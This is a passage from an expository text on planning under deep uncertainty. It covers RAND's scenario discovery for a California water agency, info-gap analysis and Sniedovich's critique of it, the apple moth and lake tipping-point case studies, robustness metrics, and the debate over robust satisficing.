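PRIM again found three conditions that had to occur together: a large fall in precipitation, a large effect of climate change on imports, and some reduction in the rain soaking into the basin. The recycling goal was no longer one of the conditions, even though the team was still varying when the agency reached its milestones. According to Lempert, three factors explained 70 percent of the high-cost futures. If that figure is the box's coverage, about 36 of the 120 failures lay outside it.

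The team compared nine strategies. One kept the 2005 plan unchanged, four added measures at the start and then stayed fixed, and four were adaptive, with a signpost and a response prepared in advance. The signpost was the agency's supply reserve, the gap between the water it could obtain and the water its customers needed. At reviews in 2015, 2020, 2025 and later, the agency would check the average reserve over five years. If it had fallen below a set level, the agency would add more efficiency measures and capture more storm water to refill the basin.

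Adding this rule to the 2005 plan, with no extra measures at the start, cut the number of futures in which it failed from about 120 to 30. Combining the rule with early measures, such as more efficient water use, reduced the failures further. The most ambitious fixed strategy removed nearly all of them by adopting every enhancement at once: more efficiency, more storm-water capture, faster recycling and a larger programme for storing water for dry years. The storage programme would help in temporary droughts, but not if the climate became permanently drier.

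A signpost based on reserves is useful when plans are only partly achieved because the agency doesn't need to know in advance which assumption will fail. Low rainfall, weak imports and a late recycling plant all reduce the reserve. The drawback is that a five-year average responds slowly and new efficiency programmes take time to save water, which may be one reason why 30 failures remained.

The fall from 120 to 30 probably exaggerates what the agency gained from the study. Hardly any agency would follow a failing plan for 35 years, so the unchanged plan is a weak baseline. A fairer question is whether the agency should do more now even if it can revise the plan later, and the study found that it should. RAND reported that many local measures would be cheaper than future imports, so early action would lower costs as well as risks. However, the most ambitious strategies would also use up staff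 time and political goodwill, which the cost figures did not include.

According to Lempert, the analysis helped the agency decide to invest more in efficiency in the near term, monitor the results and adapt later. The work continued, and the appendices to the Inland Empire Utilities Agency's integrated resources plan, *2015 IRP* (2015), include a RAND memo on climate resilience.

RAND later tested the 2015 plan of the Metropolitan Water District, the large regional supplier with which the agency had its dry-year storage programme. RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* lists climate change, population and the completion of improvements to California's Bay-Delta water system among the uncertainties. This was another test of a plan that might be only partly carried out. The researchers described how the district could monitor the investments it had already chosen,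 but they did not compare alternative strategies.

### Can decision makers use the boxes?

The team also studied how people reacted to the method. *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008) describes workshops with the agency, whose participants included managers, technical staff, local elected officials and community groups. Three of the workshops compared traditional scenarios, probability forecasts and scenario discovery.

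In surveys, participants agreed strongly that scenario discovery gave results they could use in planning, but disagreed strongly that it was easy to explain to decision makers. For traditional scenarios, they agreed somewhat with both statements. The simple table of wet and dry futures had already given the agency much of what it needed, including the message that its own goals mattered. The main advantages of scenario discovery were the more useful detail it provided and the discussion of adaptive strategies it started. After a fourth workshop, 35 percent of participants said the consequences of a bad change in climate now seemed more serious.

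These reactions came from one agency, which had a research team available to explain the results. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, later evaluated scenarios of this kind using behavioural experiments and structured interviews with decision makers. Such tests matter because a box with excellent coverage and density is of little use if decision makers can't remember what it contains.

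### Slanted boundaries, small samples and cutoffs

The shape of PRIM's boxes is a particular problem for partly achieved plans. Each side of a box limits only one factor, but the boundary between success and failure often slants, because a large shortfall in one place can do as much damage as moderate shortfalls in two.

Suppose a water plan can lose between 1 and 10 units of water through low rainfall and between 1 and 10 through missed recycling goals. It fails if the total loss is 15 or more. If losses are whole numbers, there are 100 possible futures. The plan fails in 21 of them, and no box fits those 21 well.

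| Box | Futures | Failures | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both losses at least 5 | 36 | 21 | 58% | 100% |
| Both losses at least 7 | 16 | 15 | 94% | 71% |
| Rainfall loss at least 8, recycling loss at least 7 | 12 | 12 | 100% | 57% |

The rule "total loss of at least 15" has perfect coverage and density, but PRIM can't find it while it treats the two losses separately. One remedy is to rotate the axes first using principal component analysis, which combines related inputs into new variables, so that the boxes can follow a slanted boundary. But the new variables may be hard to explain, especially if they mix quantities as different as rainfall and the cost of imports. If the analysts know which shortfalls can substitute for each other, it is simpler to add the total as an extra factor and run PRIM again.

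PRIM may also restrict a factor that looks important only by chance, because each cut leaves fewer futures in the box. In a box of 20, a single result changes the density by five percentage points. Bryant and Lempert proposed two checks. In the first, analysts run PRIM on several random subsets of the results and see whether it keeps selecting the same factors. In the second, they remove one restriction from the box and estimate the probability that its apparent benefit arose by chance. Bryant and Lempert called this estimate a "quasi-p-value" because an ordinary significance test assumes that nobody has already searched the data for the best-looking box.

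Neither check can correct a poor choice of ranges. The team left out every future with rising precipitation, so the 120 failures in 200 futures do not mean that the agency's plan had a 60 percent chance of failing. Including those futures would have lowered the share of failures without changing the plan. The density of a box can also change if analysts sample some parts of it more heavily than others.

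The results also depend on the cost limit that analysts use to separate success from failure. With a limit of $3.75 billion, a future that costs $3.74 billion counts as a success, while one that costs $3.76 billion counts as a failure, the same as one that costs $5.3 billion. Analysts can raise and lower the limit to check whether the same conditions keep appearing. They can also show people the full spread of costs. Participants in the fourth workshop preferred a scatter plot of the individual futures to a histogram.

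Changing the measure of failure can affect the results even more than changing the threshold. When the team measured failure by shortages, missed recycling goals helped to identify the futures in which the plan failed, but they did not when it measured failure by costs. The two rounds also covered different futures and periods, which may explain part of the difference. An analyst who had seen only the cost result might still have told the agency that its plan did not depend on meeting the recycling goal, and that advice could have led to water shortages in a dry future.

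## Info-gap analysis of a promising plan and a familiar one

The RAND team in California had to decide how dry the climate might become before it ran the water plan through 200 futures. Sometimes planners have an estimate but no idea how far off it might be, so they cannot set a range. Ben-Haim developed info-gap analysis for this situation, to measure how much error in an estimate a plan can tolerate. An "info-gap" is the gap between what planners know and what they would need to know to make a reliable decision.

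Ben-Haim often illustrates the method with the "innovation dilemma", a choice between a new option that promises more but that planners understand less well, and a familiar option that promises less. *Managing innovation dilemmas* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives new drugs, energy sources and teaching methods as examples, and adds that the dilemma can arise without new technology, as when social attitudes change. The choice is easy if the familiar option is clearly unacceptable or clearly good enough. *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (Ben-Haim, 2012) argues that in between, the right choice depends on what the planner needs, and a general rule such as "always try to improve" will not settle it.

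### A model, a requirement and a family of errors

An info-gap analysis has three parts, which Ben-Haim (2008), in *Info-Gap Economics*, describes as follows:

- The **system model** calculates the result of each option for any given values of the uncertain inputs.
- The **performance requirement** is the worst result the planner will accept. This makes the planner a satisficer.
- The **uncertainty model** is a series of nested sets of possible values. The smallest set contains only the best estimate. Each larger set contains everything in the smaller ones, plus values further from the estimate.

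A number *h*, called the horizon of uncertainty, gives the size of a set. There is no largest set, so the analyst doesn't have to name a worst case or assign probabilities.

A contaminated site at Los Alamos National Laboratory shows how the parts of an info-gap analysis work together. Harp and Vesselinov (2018), in *Contaminant remediation decision analysis using information gap theory*, considered how much of a spilled contaminant to remove from the soil above a drinking-water aquifer. Their system model predicts the contaminant's concentration at a point near the spill, and the requirement is that this concentration never exceeds the legal limit. The main uncertainty is how fast the contaminant will reach the aquifer, which depends on rain and melting snow. Each set in the info-gap model of this uncertainty contains every flow pattern whose total deviation from the estimate is within a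 given amount, whether the deviation comes from one extreme event or many small ones.

The robustness of a plan is the largest error at which it is still certain to meet the requirement. For plan *q* and requirement *r*:

robustness(*q*, *r*) = the largest *h* for which min R(*q*, *u*) ≥ *r*, taking the minimum over all *u* in U(*h*)

Here U(*h*) is the set of size *h*, *u* is one possible set of values for the inputs, and R(*q*, *u*) is the plan's result if those values are correct.

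If the planner requires exactly the result that the model predicts, robustness is zero, because the smallest unfavourable error causes a miss. Robustness rises as the planner relaxes the requirement, which leaves room for error. Ben-Haim concludes that planners should not rank options by their predicted results. That conclusion needs some care, because even an excellent prediction has zero robustness in this sense. The important measure is how quickly robustness grows as the planner asks for less.

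### Where the curves cross

As in the example with eight futures, suppose that Plan A promises 100 and Plan B promises 70. This time the assumptions can fail by degrees. Plan A is new, and each unit of error can cost it 60. Plan B is familiar, and each unit can cost it 20. With an error of up to *h*, the worst result is 100 − 60*h* for A and 70 − 20*h* for B. Setting each of these equal to the requirement *r* and solving for *h* gives:

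robustness of A = (100 − *r*) ÷ 60

robustness of B = (70 − *r*) ÷ 20

If the answer is negative, the plan misses the requirement even when the estimates are right, and its robustness counts as zero.

| Requirement | Robustness of A | Robustness of B | More robust plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.33 | 0 | A |
| 65 | 0.58 | 0.25 | A |
| 55 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Equal |
| 40 | 1.00 | 1.50 | B |
| 10 | 1.50 | 3.00 | B |

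On this measure, a planner who needs 65 should choose A, because B is expected to deliver only 5 more than that and an error of 0.25 would use up the margin. A planner who needs 40 should choose B. A has the larger margin, 60 against 30, but error reduces it three times as fast. Lowering the requirement by one point adds one point to both margins, and that point protects B against three times as much error as A. The two plans are therefore equally robust at a requirement of 55, and B is more robust at any lower requirement.

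Ben-Haim calls this switch a preference reversal. *Info-Gap Economics* proves that, for a simple class of models, the robustness curves of two options cross only if the option with the better estimate is also more sensitive to error. If A had the better estimate and also lost less per unit of error, it would be more robust at every requirement.

The same curves show how much of each plan's benefit remains at a given error. At an error of 1, A is sure to deliver only 40 of its predicted 100, while B is sure to deliver 50 of its 70. Both plans have gradual loss, so a planner can make either one safer by lowering the requirement. If A instead had threshold loss, with the limit at an error of 0.5, its worst result just before the collapse would be 70. Lowering the requirement from 70 to 40, or even to 10, would then leave its robustness at 0.5, because the plan would collapse at any larger error.

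Errors can also be favourable. The opportuneness function gives the smallest error at which a windfall becomes possible, so a lower value is better. If favourable errors add as much as unfavourable ones take away, a result of 130 requires an error of 0.5 under A but 3 under B. A planner who finds two options about equally robust can use opportuneness to choose between them.

### Errors in two estimates at once

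The shape of the nested sets determines how an info-gap analysis handles joint failures. Suppose Plan A's result depends on two estimates, and each unit of error in either can lower it by 30. The analyst could let both estimates be wrong by up to *h* at the same time. The possible errors then form a square, and the worst loss, at one corner, is 60 per unit of *h*, as in the example above.

The analyst could instead assume that the larger the error in one estimate, the smaller the error in the other can be. The possible errors then form a circle, and the worst loss is √(30² + 30²), or about 42 per unit. Ben-Haim uses both kinds of set, which become boxes and ellipsoids when there are more estimates.

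| How A's two estimates can fail | Loss per unit of error | Robustness of A at a requirement of 40 | Requirement at which A and B are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fully at once (square) | 60 | 1.00 | 55 |
| Together, but within a shared limit (circle) | 42 | 1.41 | 43 |
| Only one at a time | 30 | 2.00 | 10 |

If B's curve stays the same, its robustness at a requirement of 40 is 1.5. An analyst who tested A's estimates one at a time would therefore choose A, while one who let them fail together would choose B. The choice of set is an assumption about how failures combine, and it can decide the result even though the calculation uses no probabilities.

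### The moth in California

Ben-Haim, Osteen and Moffitt (2013), in *Policy Dilemma of Innovation*, applied the method to a dispute about the light brown apple moth, an Australian insect that reportedly feeds on more than 250 types of plant. The moth turned up in Berkeley, California, in 2007. A federal and state programme set out to eradicate it, partly by spraying pheromones from the air, and one estimate put possible crop losses at $2.6 billion a year if it went uncontrolled. But several entomologists at the University of California thought the moth had been in the state for decades, could not be eradicated and was doing no damage to crops. Residents objected to the spraying, and a state court suspended it in 2008.

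The paper describes three groups of experts, with numbers typical of the real case. Optimists think the moth is harmless. Pessimists expect a loss of $1.1 billion a year whatever the government does. Activists think a programme costing $0.09 billion would limit the loss to $0.55 billion, but they admit that it could cause further damage of its own, such as trade sanctions or harm to people's health. For the basic comparison, Ben-Haim and colleagues used these estimates:

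| Policy | Programme cost | Estimated loss | Total | One unit of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| Intervene | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

(Billions of dollars a year.)

Because a lower loss is better, the robustness of each policy is the largest acceptable loss minus its estimated total loss, divided by the unit of error. The two robustness curves cross at a loss of about $1.4 billion. Doing nothing is more robust if the policymaker can accept a loss larger than that, and intervention is more robust otherwise.

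The more robust option may still not be robust enough. If the largest acceptable loss is $1.1 billion, doing nothing has zero robustness and intervention has 0.84. (The paper gives 1, which seems to leave out the cost of the programme.) Less than one unit of error would take the loss over the limit. Ben-Haim and colleagues argue that a policymaker who believes the estimates could be wrong by "a few" units should not rely on either policy to keep losses that low. With three units of error, the loss could reach $1.7 billion if the government did nothing and about $2.3 billion if it intervened, so this policymaker would do nothing.

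That advice depends heavily on the units of error. Each policy has its own unit, which analysts can take from historical data or expert judgement. The unit for intervention is $0.55 billion, as large as the estimated loss. If it were $0.35 billion, the curves would cross at about $1.7 billion, and the two policies would be almost equal at three units of error. The case for doing nothing would largely disappear, even though the estimated losses and the requirement were unchanged.

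Ben-Haim and colleagues also tried a two-period version in which the policymaker assigns a degree of belief to each group of experts. With 20 percent on the optimists and 40 percent on each of the other groups, the curves still crossed, at about $2.2 billion. With 70 percent on the optimists, they did not cross, and doing nothing was the most robust policy at every level of acceptable loss. The method works without these probabilities, but in this case they could determine whether there was a dilemma.

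The study came too late to affect the original decision. Officials had already concluded that the moth had spread too far to eradicate and had turned to containing it.

### Sniedovich's objections

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has criticized info-gap theory in writing since 2006, including in a 2022 review. *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (Sniedovich, 2007) makes the main objections, which are that info-gap is an old decision rule under a new name and that it tests a plan only near an estimate that nobody should trust.

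Maximin, a rule the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in 1945, recommends the option with the best worst case. In Sniedovich's example, a person may open only one of four envelopes. One contains either $201 or $202. Another might contain $500 million but might also contain $2. A person following maximin chooses the first envelope, because $201 is the highest guaranteed amount.

Sniedovich proved that info-gap is a special case of maximin, although Ben-Haim had described it as radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty. In the proof, the planner chooses a plan and an error size *h*, and an adversary then picks the worst values within that size. The planner scores *h* if the plan still meets the requirement and zero otherwise. In the earlier example, with a requirement of 40, the planner can score at most 1 with Plan A and at most 1.5 with Plan B. Maximin therefore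 selects Plan B, and its score of 1.5 is also its info-gap robustness.

The objection about the estimate matters more in practice. Sniedovich argues that under severe uncertainty the best estimate is poor and probably far from the truth, so there is no good reason to concentrate on the values around it. A plan's robustness score depends only on the smallest error at which the plan fails, so the score would be the same whether the possible values ended just past that point or went on indefinitely.

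Sniedovich illustrates this with an investor who divides a fixed sum between two securities and needs a return of at least 10. If the estimated returns are 16 and 14, the most robust choice is to put 60 percent in the first security, for a robustness of 7.2. If both estimates are 20, the best split is half and half, with a robustness of 14.1. Without a reason to prefer one pair of estimates, the investor has no reason to prefer either split. In a 2009 entry in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, Sniedovich also drew an example in which the info-gap ranking looks perverse. The option with the higher robustness misses the requirement over most of the possible values, while the other option meets it over most of them.

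The journal *Risk Analysis* published a later version of the criticism, Sniedovich's *Fooled by local robustness* (2012), in the same issue as a reply from Ben-Haim. Ben-Haim argues that a maximin analyst has to identify a meaningful worst case, which may be impossible when people barely understand the system, but that an info-gap analyst can still work out how much error a plan will tolerate. The planner can be confident in the plan over a wide range of conditions if it tolerates a large error, but only close to the estimate if it tolerates a small one. Ben-Haim leaves the analyst to judge what counts as large.

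Ben-Haim also argues that the more robust option is often the more likely to succeed, even when nobody knows the probabilities. This is plausible if, for example, the errors in two plans follow the same probability distribution when measured in each plan's own units. A plan that tolerates 1.5 units is then at least as likely to succeed as one that tolerates 1. But a planner who knows that the units are comparable in this way already knows something about the probabilities. In Ben-Haim's *Info-Gap Economics*, the link between robustness and likelihood of success usually fails if the requirement has both an upper and a lower limit, as an inflation target might.

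### How much of the criticism holds

Sniedovich seems to be right about maximin. The adversary in the proof chooses only from the set that the planner has selected, so the proof doesn't need an overall worst case, and Ben-Haim's reply does not refute it. This makes little difference to planners, however. Even Sniedovich says that the flaw is relying on a single estimate, not using maximin. Info-gap analysis can still be a convenient way to find how much error a plan will tolerate.

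The objection about the estimate is stronger, and Ben-Haim's reply only partly answers it. The analyst has to judge whether a robustness of 1.5 is large, but chose the method because nobody knew how large the errors could be. Sniedovich (2011), in a later entry in the *Reviews*, quotes a 2009 paper by Jim Hall and a co-author in which they assumed that values become less likely the further they are from the estimate. That assumption would justify starting from the estimate, but it is a claim about likelihood, which info-gap theory is supposed to do without.

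Still, the objection doesn't defeat every info-gap ranking. Suppose Plans A and B depend on the same uncertain quantity, so they always face the same error. With a requirement of 40, A succeeds if the unfavourable error is 1 or less, and B succeeds if it is 1.5 or less. B then meets the requirement in every future in which A does, and in some others, however bad the estimate was. The ranking becomes doubtful if the plans face different errors, as the two moth policies do, or if a plan fails at moderate errors but recovers at larger ones.

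An outside comparison also gives the method some support. Troffaes and Gosling (2011), in *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, examined how many animals customs officials should test in an imported herd of 250. Testing costs money, but letting an infected animal through costs far more. They began with an infection probability of zero for each animal and widened the range upwards, rather than starting from a doubtful central estimate. If officials could accept an expected cost of 3 million units, the most robust choice was to test 10 animals, which kept the expected cost within that limit for any infection probability up to about 0.15 percent. Testing 10 was also the best choice in a conventional probabilistic analysis with an average infection probability of 0.16 percent.

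Troffaes and Gosling then proved that, under fairly general conditions, an info-gap solution is also defensible in a theory that uses many probability distributions at once, in the sense that no alternative has a lower expected loss under all of them. Many options may meet this modest standard, but the result does mean that info-gap choices are not arbitrary in such cases.

A planner can sensibly repeat the analysis from several estimates, as Sniedovich recommends, and check whether the same plan ranks first each time. In the example, A looks more than twice as robust as B at a requirement of 65, but the two would be equally robust if A's prospects were really 80 instead of 100.

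### Info-gap and RDM on the same climate problem

Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012), in *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, applied info-gap analysis and RDM to the same problem. Hall had published several info-gap studies, so the team had experience with both methods. They compared greenhouse gas emissions paths when the climate might respond abruptly past an uncertain threshold and governments might learn about that threshold over time.

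They used a modified version of DICE, an economic model of climate change. McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012) had used it to study different decision criteria in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?* The modified model allows for a costly collapse of a system of Atlantic Ocean currents if carbon dioxide rises above the threshold. According to Sniedovich's review of a 2011 manuscript of the comparison, the team considered four strategies in 2,662 futures.

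The two methods led to similar but not identical policy recommendations. Hall and colleagues found that the methods differ in the order of their steps, their treatment of gains and losses, and their use of incomplete information about probabilities. Some of these differences follow from the methods' design. An info-gap analyst measures outwards from one estimate and assesses windfalls separately, while an RDM analyst covers the whole collection of futures from the start and often uses regret.

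Sniedovich objected that with so few strategies and futures, the team could have checked every combination and did not need a method that starts from one estimate. This is a fair objection for small models. If a computer can cover all the futures that people consider plausible, a planner probably learns more from seeing where each strategy fails than from the distance between the estimate and its first failure. Info-gap is more useful when people cannot agree on the limits of those futures, or when a planner wants a quick check on how much error a favoured plan can tolerate. Sniedovich also complained that the manuscript did not specify how the model scored the strategies, so the results could not be reproduced from the paper. The agreement between the methods is mildly reassuring, but it comes from one problem and one model, and any mistake in the model would have affected both methods.

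No info-gap study of AI governance appears to have been published as of December 2026. The innovation dilemma would fit some governance choices well, such as choosing between an untried treaty to limit AI training and more familiar export controls on computer chips. The units of error would be the hardest part to defend, because there is no record of earlier treaties of this kind to estimate them from. An analyst could instead calculate how large the treaty's unit of error would have to be for export controls to be the more robust choice, and ask the people who disagree whether an error that large is believable.

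## A lake with an unknown tipping point, and the choice of decision rule

If crossing a threshold would cause a loss, the planner may not learn where the threshold is until the plan has crossed it. Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, studied this problem with a simple model of a village beside a clear lake. The villagers want economic development, which adds pollution. The lake can absorb some pollution, but beyond an unknown level the water suddenly turns cloudy, sometimes permanently. Abrupt climate change poses a similar problem on a larger scale.

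People who maximize expected utility, the average benefit weighted by probability, can make a lake collapse periodically if they are unsure where its threshold is. Peterson, Carpenter and Brock showed this in 2003, according to *The Lake Problem*, an online guide to the research. Lempert and Collins later compared expected-utility maximization with the precautionary principle and three kinds of robustness.

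### How the lake turns cloudy

In ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), an exercise for a university course, the instructor sets out the model and re-runs part of the study. The pollutant is phosphorus, and its concentration *X* changes from year to year as follows:

X(next year) = B × X + b + L, if X is below the threshold

X(next year) = B × X + b + L + r, if X is at or above the threshold

*B* = 0.2 is the share of phosphorus that stays in the lake from one year to the next. The natural inflow *b* varies randomly, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.04. *L* is the pollution the village adds, and the only quantity it controls. A cloudy lake also recycles phosphorus, which adds *r* = 0.25 a year.

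If the village adds the same amount L every year, a clear lake settles at (0.1 + L) ÷ 0.8 and a cloudy lake at (0.35 + L) ÷ 0.8. A cloudy lake with no added pollution therefore settles at about 0.44. If the threshold is higher than that, the villagers can restore the lake by stopping all pollution. If it is lower, the lake stays cloudy whatever they do.

Each unit of pollution brings the village a benefit of 1, a cloudy lake costs it 10 a year, and cutting pollution also has a small cost. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a permanently cloudy lake costs about 325 over 100 years, while adding 0.4 units of pollution every year brings a benefit of only about 13.

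### Learning too late

The villagers have evidence from nearby lakes. It suggests that their threshold is between 0.3 and 0.9, and probably near 0.8. Each year they also get an imperfect reading of their own lake's threshold and adjust their estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (reading − old estimate)

*K* is the variance of the old estimate divided by the sum of that variance and the noise in the reading. If the reading is very noisy, *K* is close to zero and the estimate hardly changes.

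Lempert and Collins assumed that the readings become less noisy as the lake approaches its threshold, so the villagers learn almost nothing until the lake is close to it. At a distance *d* below the threshold, the noise is exp((d ÷ 0.1)²) times as large as at the threshold. It is 2.7 times as large at a distance of 0.1, 55 times at 0.2 and about 8,100 times at 0.3.

Each of their strategies sets how much pollution to allow at first, how much to add each year, and how large a safety margin to keep. Pollution rises by that yearly amount until it reaches a target of 0.8 × the estimated threshold − 0.1 − 0.04 × the margin. If the estimate falls, the village cuts pollution to the new target.

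Strategy A is best if the evidence from nearby lakes is right. It starts at 0.31, adds at most 0.027 a year and has a margin of 2.8. With an estimate of 0.8, the target is about 0.43 and the lake settles at about 0.66. This works well if the true threshold is 0.9.

Now suppose the threshold is 0.3. The lake starts at its natural level of 0.125, and after one year of Strategy A it reaches 0.2 × 0.125 + 0.1 + 0.31 = 0.435. The lake turns cloudy before the villagers get a useful reading. The readings then become accurate and the village stops polluting, but the lake settles at 0.44 and never recovers. With a threshold of 0.6, Strategy A might also push the lake past the threshold, but the water would clear within a few years of the village stopping.

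The Californian water agency could wait for its reserves to fall before acting, because a shortage did limited damage and left time to respond. The villagers get a clear warning only near the threshold or beyond it, but they can give themselves more time by raising pollution slowly. When pollution rises by the same step each year, the concentration rises each year by that step divided by 0.8. At Strategy A's pace, the lake covers the last 0.1 before a threshold in about three years, while with a step of 0.01 it takes eight. Starting low matters even more, because Strategy A's first year can carry the lake past the range in which the villagers could have learned anything.

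### What caution costs

Strategy G moves slowly, starting at 0.01 and adding at most 0.01 a year, with a margin of 5.8. In the course exercise, the instructor averaged 100 simulated runs of A and G for each of several true thresholds. The table also includes the strictest precautionary policy, a ban on new pollution, which scores 0 because it brings no benefit and the lake almost certainly stays clear.

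| Strategy | Result if the threshold is 0.9 | Result if the threshold is 0.3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (best if the evidence is right) | 15.2 | −310.8 | 310.8 |
| G (slow and cautious) | 7.3 | −17.4 | 17.4 |
| No added pollution | 0 | 0 | 15.2 |

G's result is 8 worse than A's if the threshold is high and 293 better if it is low. G is not completely safe, because an average below zero is possible only if the lake turns cloudy in some runs.

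The exact figures are less reliable than the size of the gap. The instructor could not fully reproduce the original results and had to estimate Strategy G's settings from a graph. The re-run also caps the noise in the readings, so its villagers can learn from further away than the original formula allows.

One of Lempert and Collins's robustness criteria combines two regrets:

z × regret if the best estimate is right + (1 − z) × regret in the worst alternative

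Here *z* is the villagers' trust in their evidence. At *z* = 1 they maximize expected utility, and at *z* = 0 they prepare only for the worst. If the two thresholds in the table stand for the two cases, the ban is best when trust is below about 70 percent, G between 70 and 97 percent, and A above 97 percent. In their climate study, McInerney and colleagues similarly defined robustness as giving up a little expected performance for much better results in the worst cases.

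Under another criterion, the better strategy is the one that keeps regret within a set limit for more values of the threshold. Lempert and Collins used a limit of 12. In ENGS 199.20's comparison of A and G, G stayed within the limit at all seven thresholds tested, from 0.3 to 0.9, while A exceeded it at the three lowest. The remaining criterion favours strategies that keep later options open. Lempert and Collins concluded that a robust strategy can be preferable to the optimal one when uncertainty about a possible catastrophe is deep enough and the planner has enough strategies to choose from.

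### Different measures, different winners

A robustness measure turns a plan's results in many futures into one number. In *Robustness Metrics*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) developed a common framework for these measures and a way to tell when they will agree, and tested both on case studies from Australia, Italy and the Netherlands. In their framework, an analyst chooses whether to convert the results (into regrets, for example), which futures to count, and how to combine the numbers. Three invented plans show how much these choices can matter.

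| Plan | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Future 4 | Worst result | Largest regret | Futures with at least 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 0 of 4 |
| Q | 90 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 of 4 |
| R | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 3 of 4 |

P has the best worst result, Q has the smallest maximum regret, and R meets the requirement of 50 most often. An analyst could honestly call any of the three the most robust. Lowering the requirement to 30 would make P the most reliable plan, because it would meet that requirement in all four futures. Leaving out Future 4 would give R the best worst result.

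If one plan is at least as good as the others in every future, none of these measures will rank it below them, so they can disagree only when each plan does better in some future. In this example much depends on Future 4, so the planner should examine that future before arguing about measures. What a low result means also matters. If anything below 50 is a disaster, P's steady 30 is one too, but if 30 is enough to survive on and 0 is not, P is the safe choice. Still, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2021) note in *Guidance framework and software for understanding and achieving system robustness* that the large number of measures, and of ways to generate scenarios, makes it hard to know which to use.

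### Is robust satisficing a sound rule?

Many researchers in this field recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing the option that gives a good enough result under the widest range of conditions. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes robust satisficing as the standard of rational choice when trying to maximize utility may be self-deceptive. Info-gap robustness is one way to measure that range of conditions.

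The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, examined the decision rule that goes with RDM. RDM researchers sometimes say their method only helps people frame a decision, but they have also described robustness and satisficing as particularly suitable criteria under deep uncertainty. Mogensen and Thorstad took this recommendation seriously but doubted that anyone could yet support it with a track record, because the tools are recent and the policies in question will play out over many decades. The case for the rule therefore has to depend mainly on whether it makes sense.

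To apply the rule, a planner can count either the futures in which a strategy's result is satisfactory or the probability distributions under which its expected result is satisfactory. "Satisfactory" can mean having small regret, as it usually does in RDM, or reaching a fixed level. A rival rule, robust optimizing, favours the strategy that is best under the most distributions. Starr proposed a rule of this kind in 1966, and RDM researchers cite it as an inspiration. A planner can therefore want robustness without satisficing, so robustness and satisficing need separate justifications.

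The argument for robustness is that a policy that is best on our best probability estimates could be catastrophic under others that fit the evidence equally well, as Strategy A is for the village. It is a reply to the philosopher John Broome, who thinks policymakers facing climate change should make the best probability estimates they can and maximize expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad think the same intuition counts against rules based only on the most pessimistic distribution, or only on the two extremes. Suppose two tax policies do equally well when markets work perfectly and equally badly when they fail completely, but one does much better in between. A rule based only on the extremes would rank them equally.

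Mogensen and Thorstad defend satisficing by comparing the probability distributions to voters. Under Starr's rule, each distribution counts as one vote for the strategy that ranks highest under it. Suppose a carbon tax combined with a subsidy gets 60 percent of the votes and the tax alone gets 40 percent, so the combination wins. If someone then divides the combination into a version with a large subsidy and a version with a small one, the 60 percent may split evenly, and the tax alone wins by 40 to 30 to 30. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which each voter can support every acceptable candidate, so both versions can keep all 60 percent. This matters in policy analysis because analysts can divide almost any policy into as many versions as they like.

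The defence works only if "acceptable" means reaching a fixed level. If it means keeping regret below a limit, adding a new option can still make an old one unacceptable. In the lake example, if the village considers only A and G, then G has no regret at a threshold of 0.3. Once someone suggests banning pollution, G's regret there rises to 17.4, above the limit of 12, although nothing about G or the lake has changed. Lempert and colleagues had defended regret by arguing that leaders want choices that will not look foolish later beside the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad give more weight to consistency. They add that a runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be just as catastrophic even if it had become unavoidable.

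One worry about satisficing is that it could let a planner choose a good enough option over one that is better in every way. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that robust satisficing can be necessary but not sufficient for a good choice, so the planner can still reject the inferior option. They reach no firm verdict on the rule. Approval voting may be better than voting for a single favourite, but other voting methods, which don't need a threshold for "good enough", might be better still. They regard this possibility as the strongest obstacle to justifying the satisficing half of the rule.

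### Can a planner do without probabilities?

Defenders of expected utility object that a planner who ignores probabilities gives far-fetched futures too much weight. If Future 4 in the earlier table had a one-in-a-million chance, a planner who looked only at worst results would still choose P, and would almost certainly get 30 instead of the 60 that R would have given. Counting the futures in which a plan succeeds can be just as misleading, because splitting Future 4 into ten slightly different versions would cut R's success rate from 3 in 4 to 3 in 13.

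Mogensen and Thorstad raise the related problem that robustness may rely on hidden probabilities. R's success rate of 3 in 4 equals its probability of success if all four futures are equally likely. A planner who refuses to assign probabilities but counts the futures in which a plan succeeds has in effect treated all the futures as equally likely.

Counting probability distributions seems to avoid this, but it faces an old objection from the statistician Leonard Savage. If a planner gives equal weight to an adviser who puts the chance of failure at 20 percent and one who puts it at 60 percent, the planner's own probability is 40 percent. A possible answer is that the weights are not probabilities, because no single distribution has to be correct. When evidence is incomplete, the reasonable response may be to keep the whole set of distributions. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how convincing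 this is, partly because RDM researchers often call probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct one exists. The answer also doesn't help a planner who counts futures, since exactly one future will happen.

The better answer is to leave probabilities until the end, as RDM analysts do, and then ask how likely the failures would have to be to justify a different strategy. On the figures above, the villagers should prefer G to A if they think there is more than about a 2.6 percent chance that the threshold is as low as 0.3. Taken at face value, the evidence from nearby lakes implies only about a 0.5 percent chance that the threshold is low enough for the damage to be permanent.

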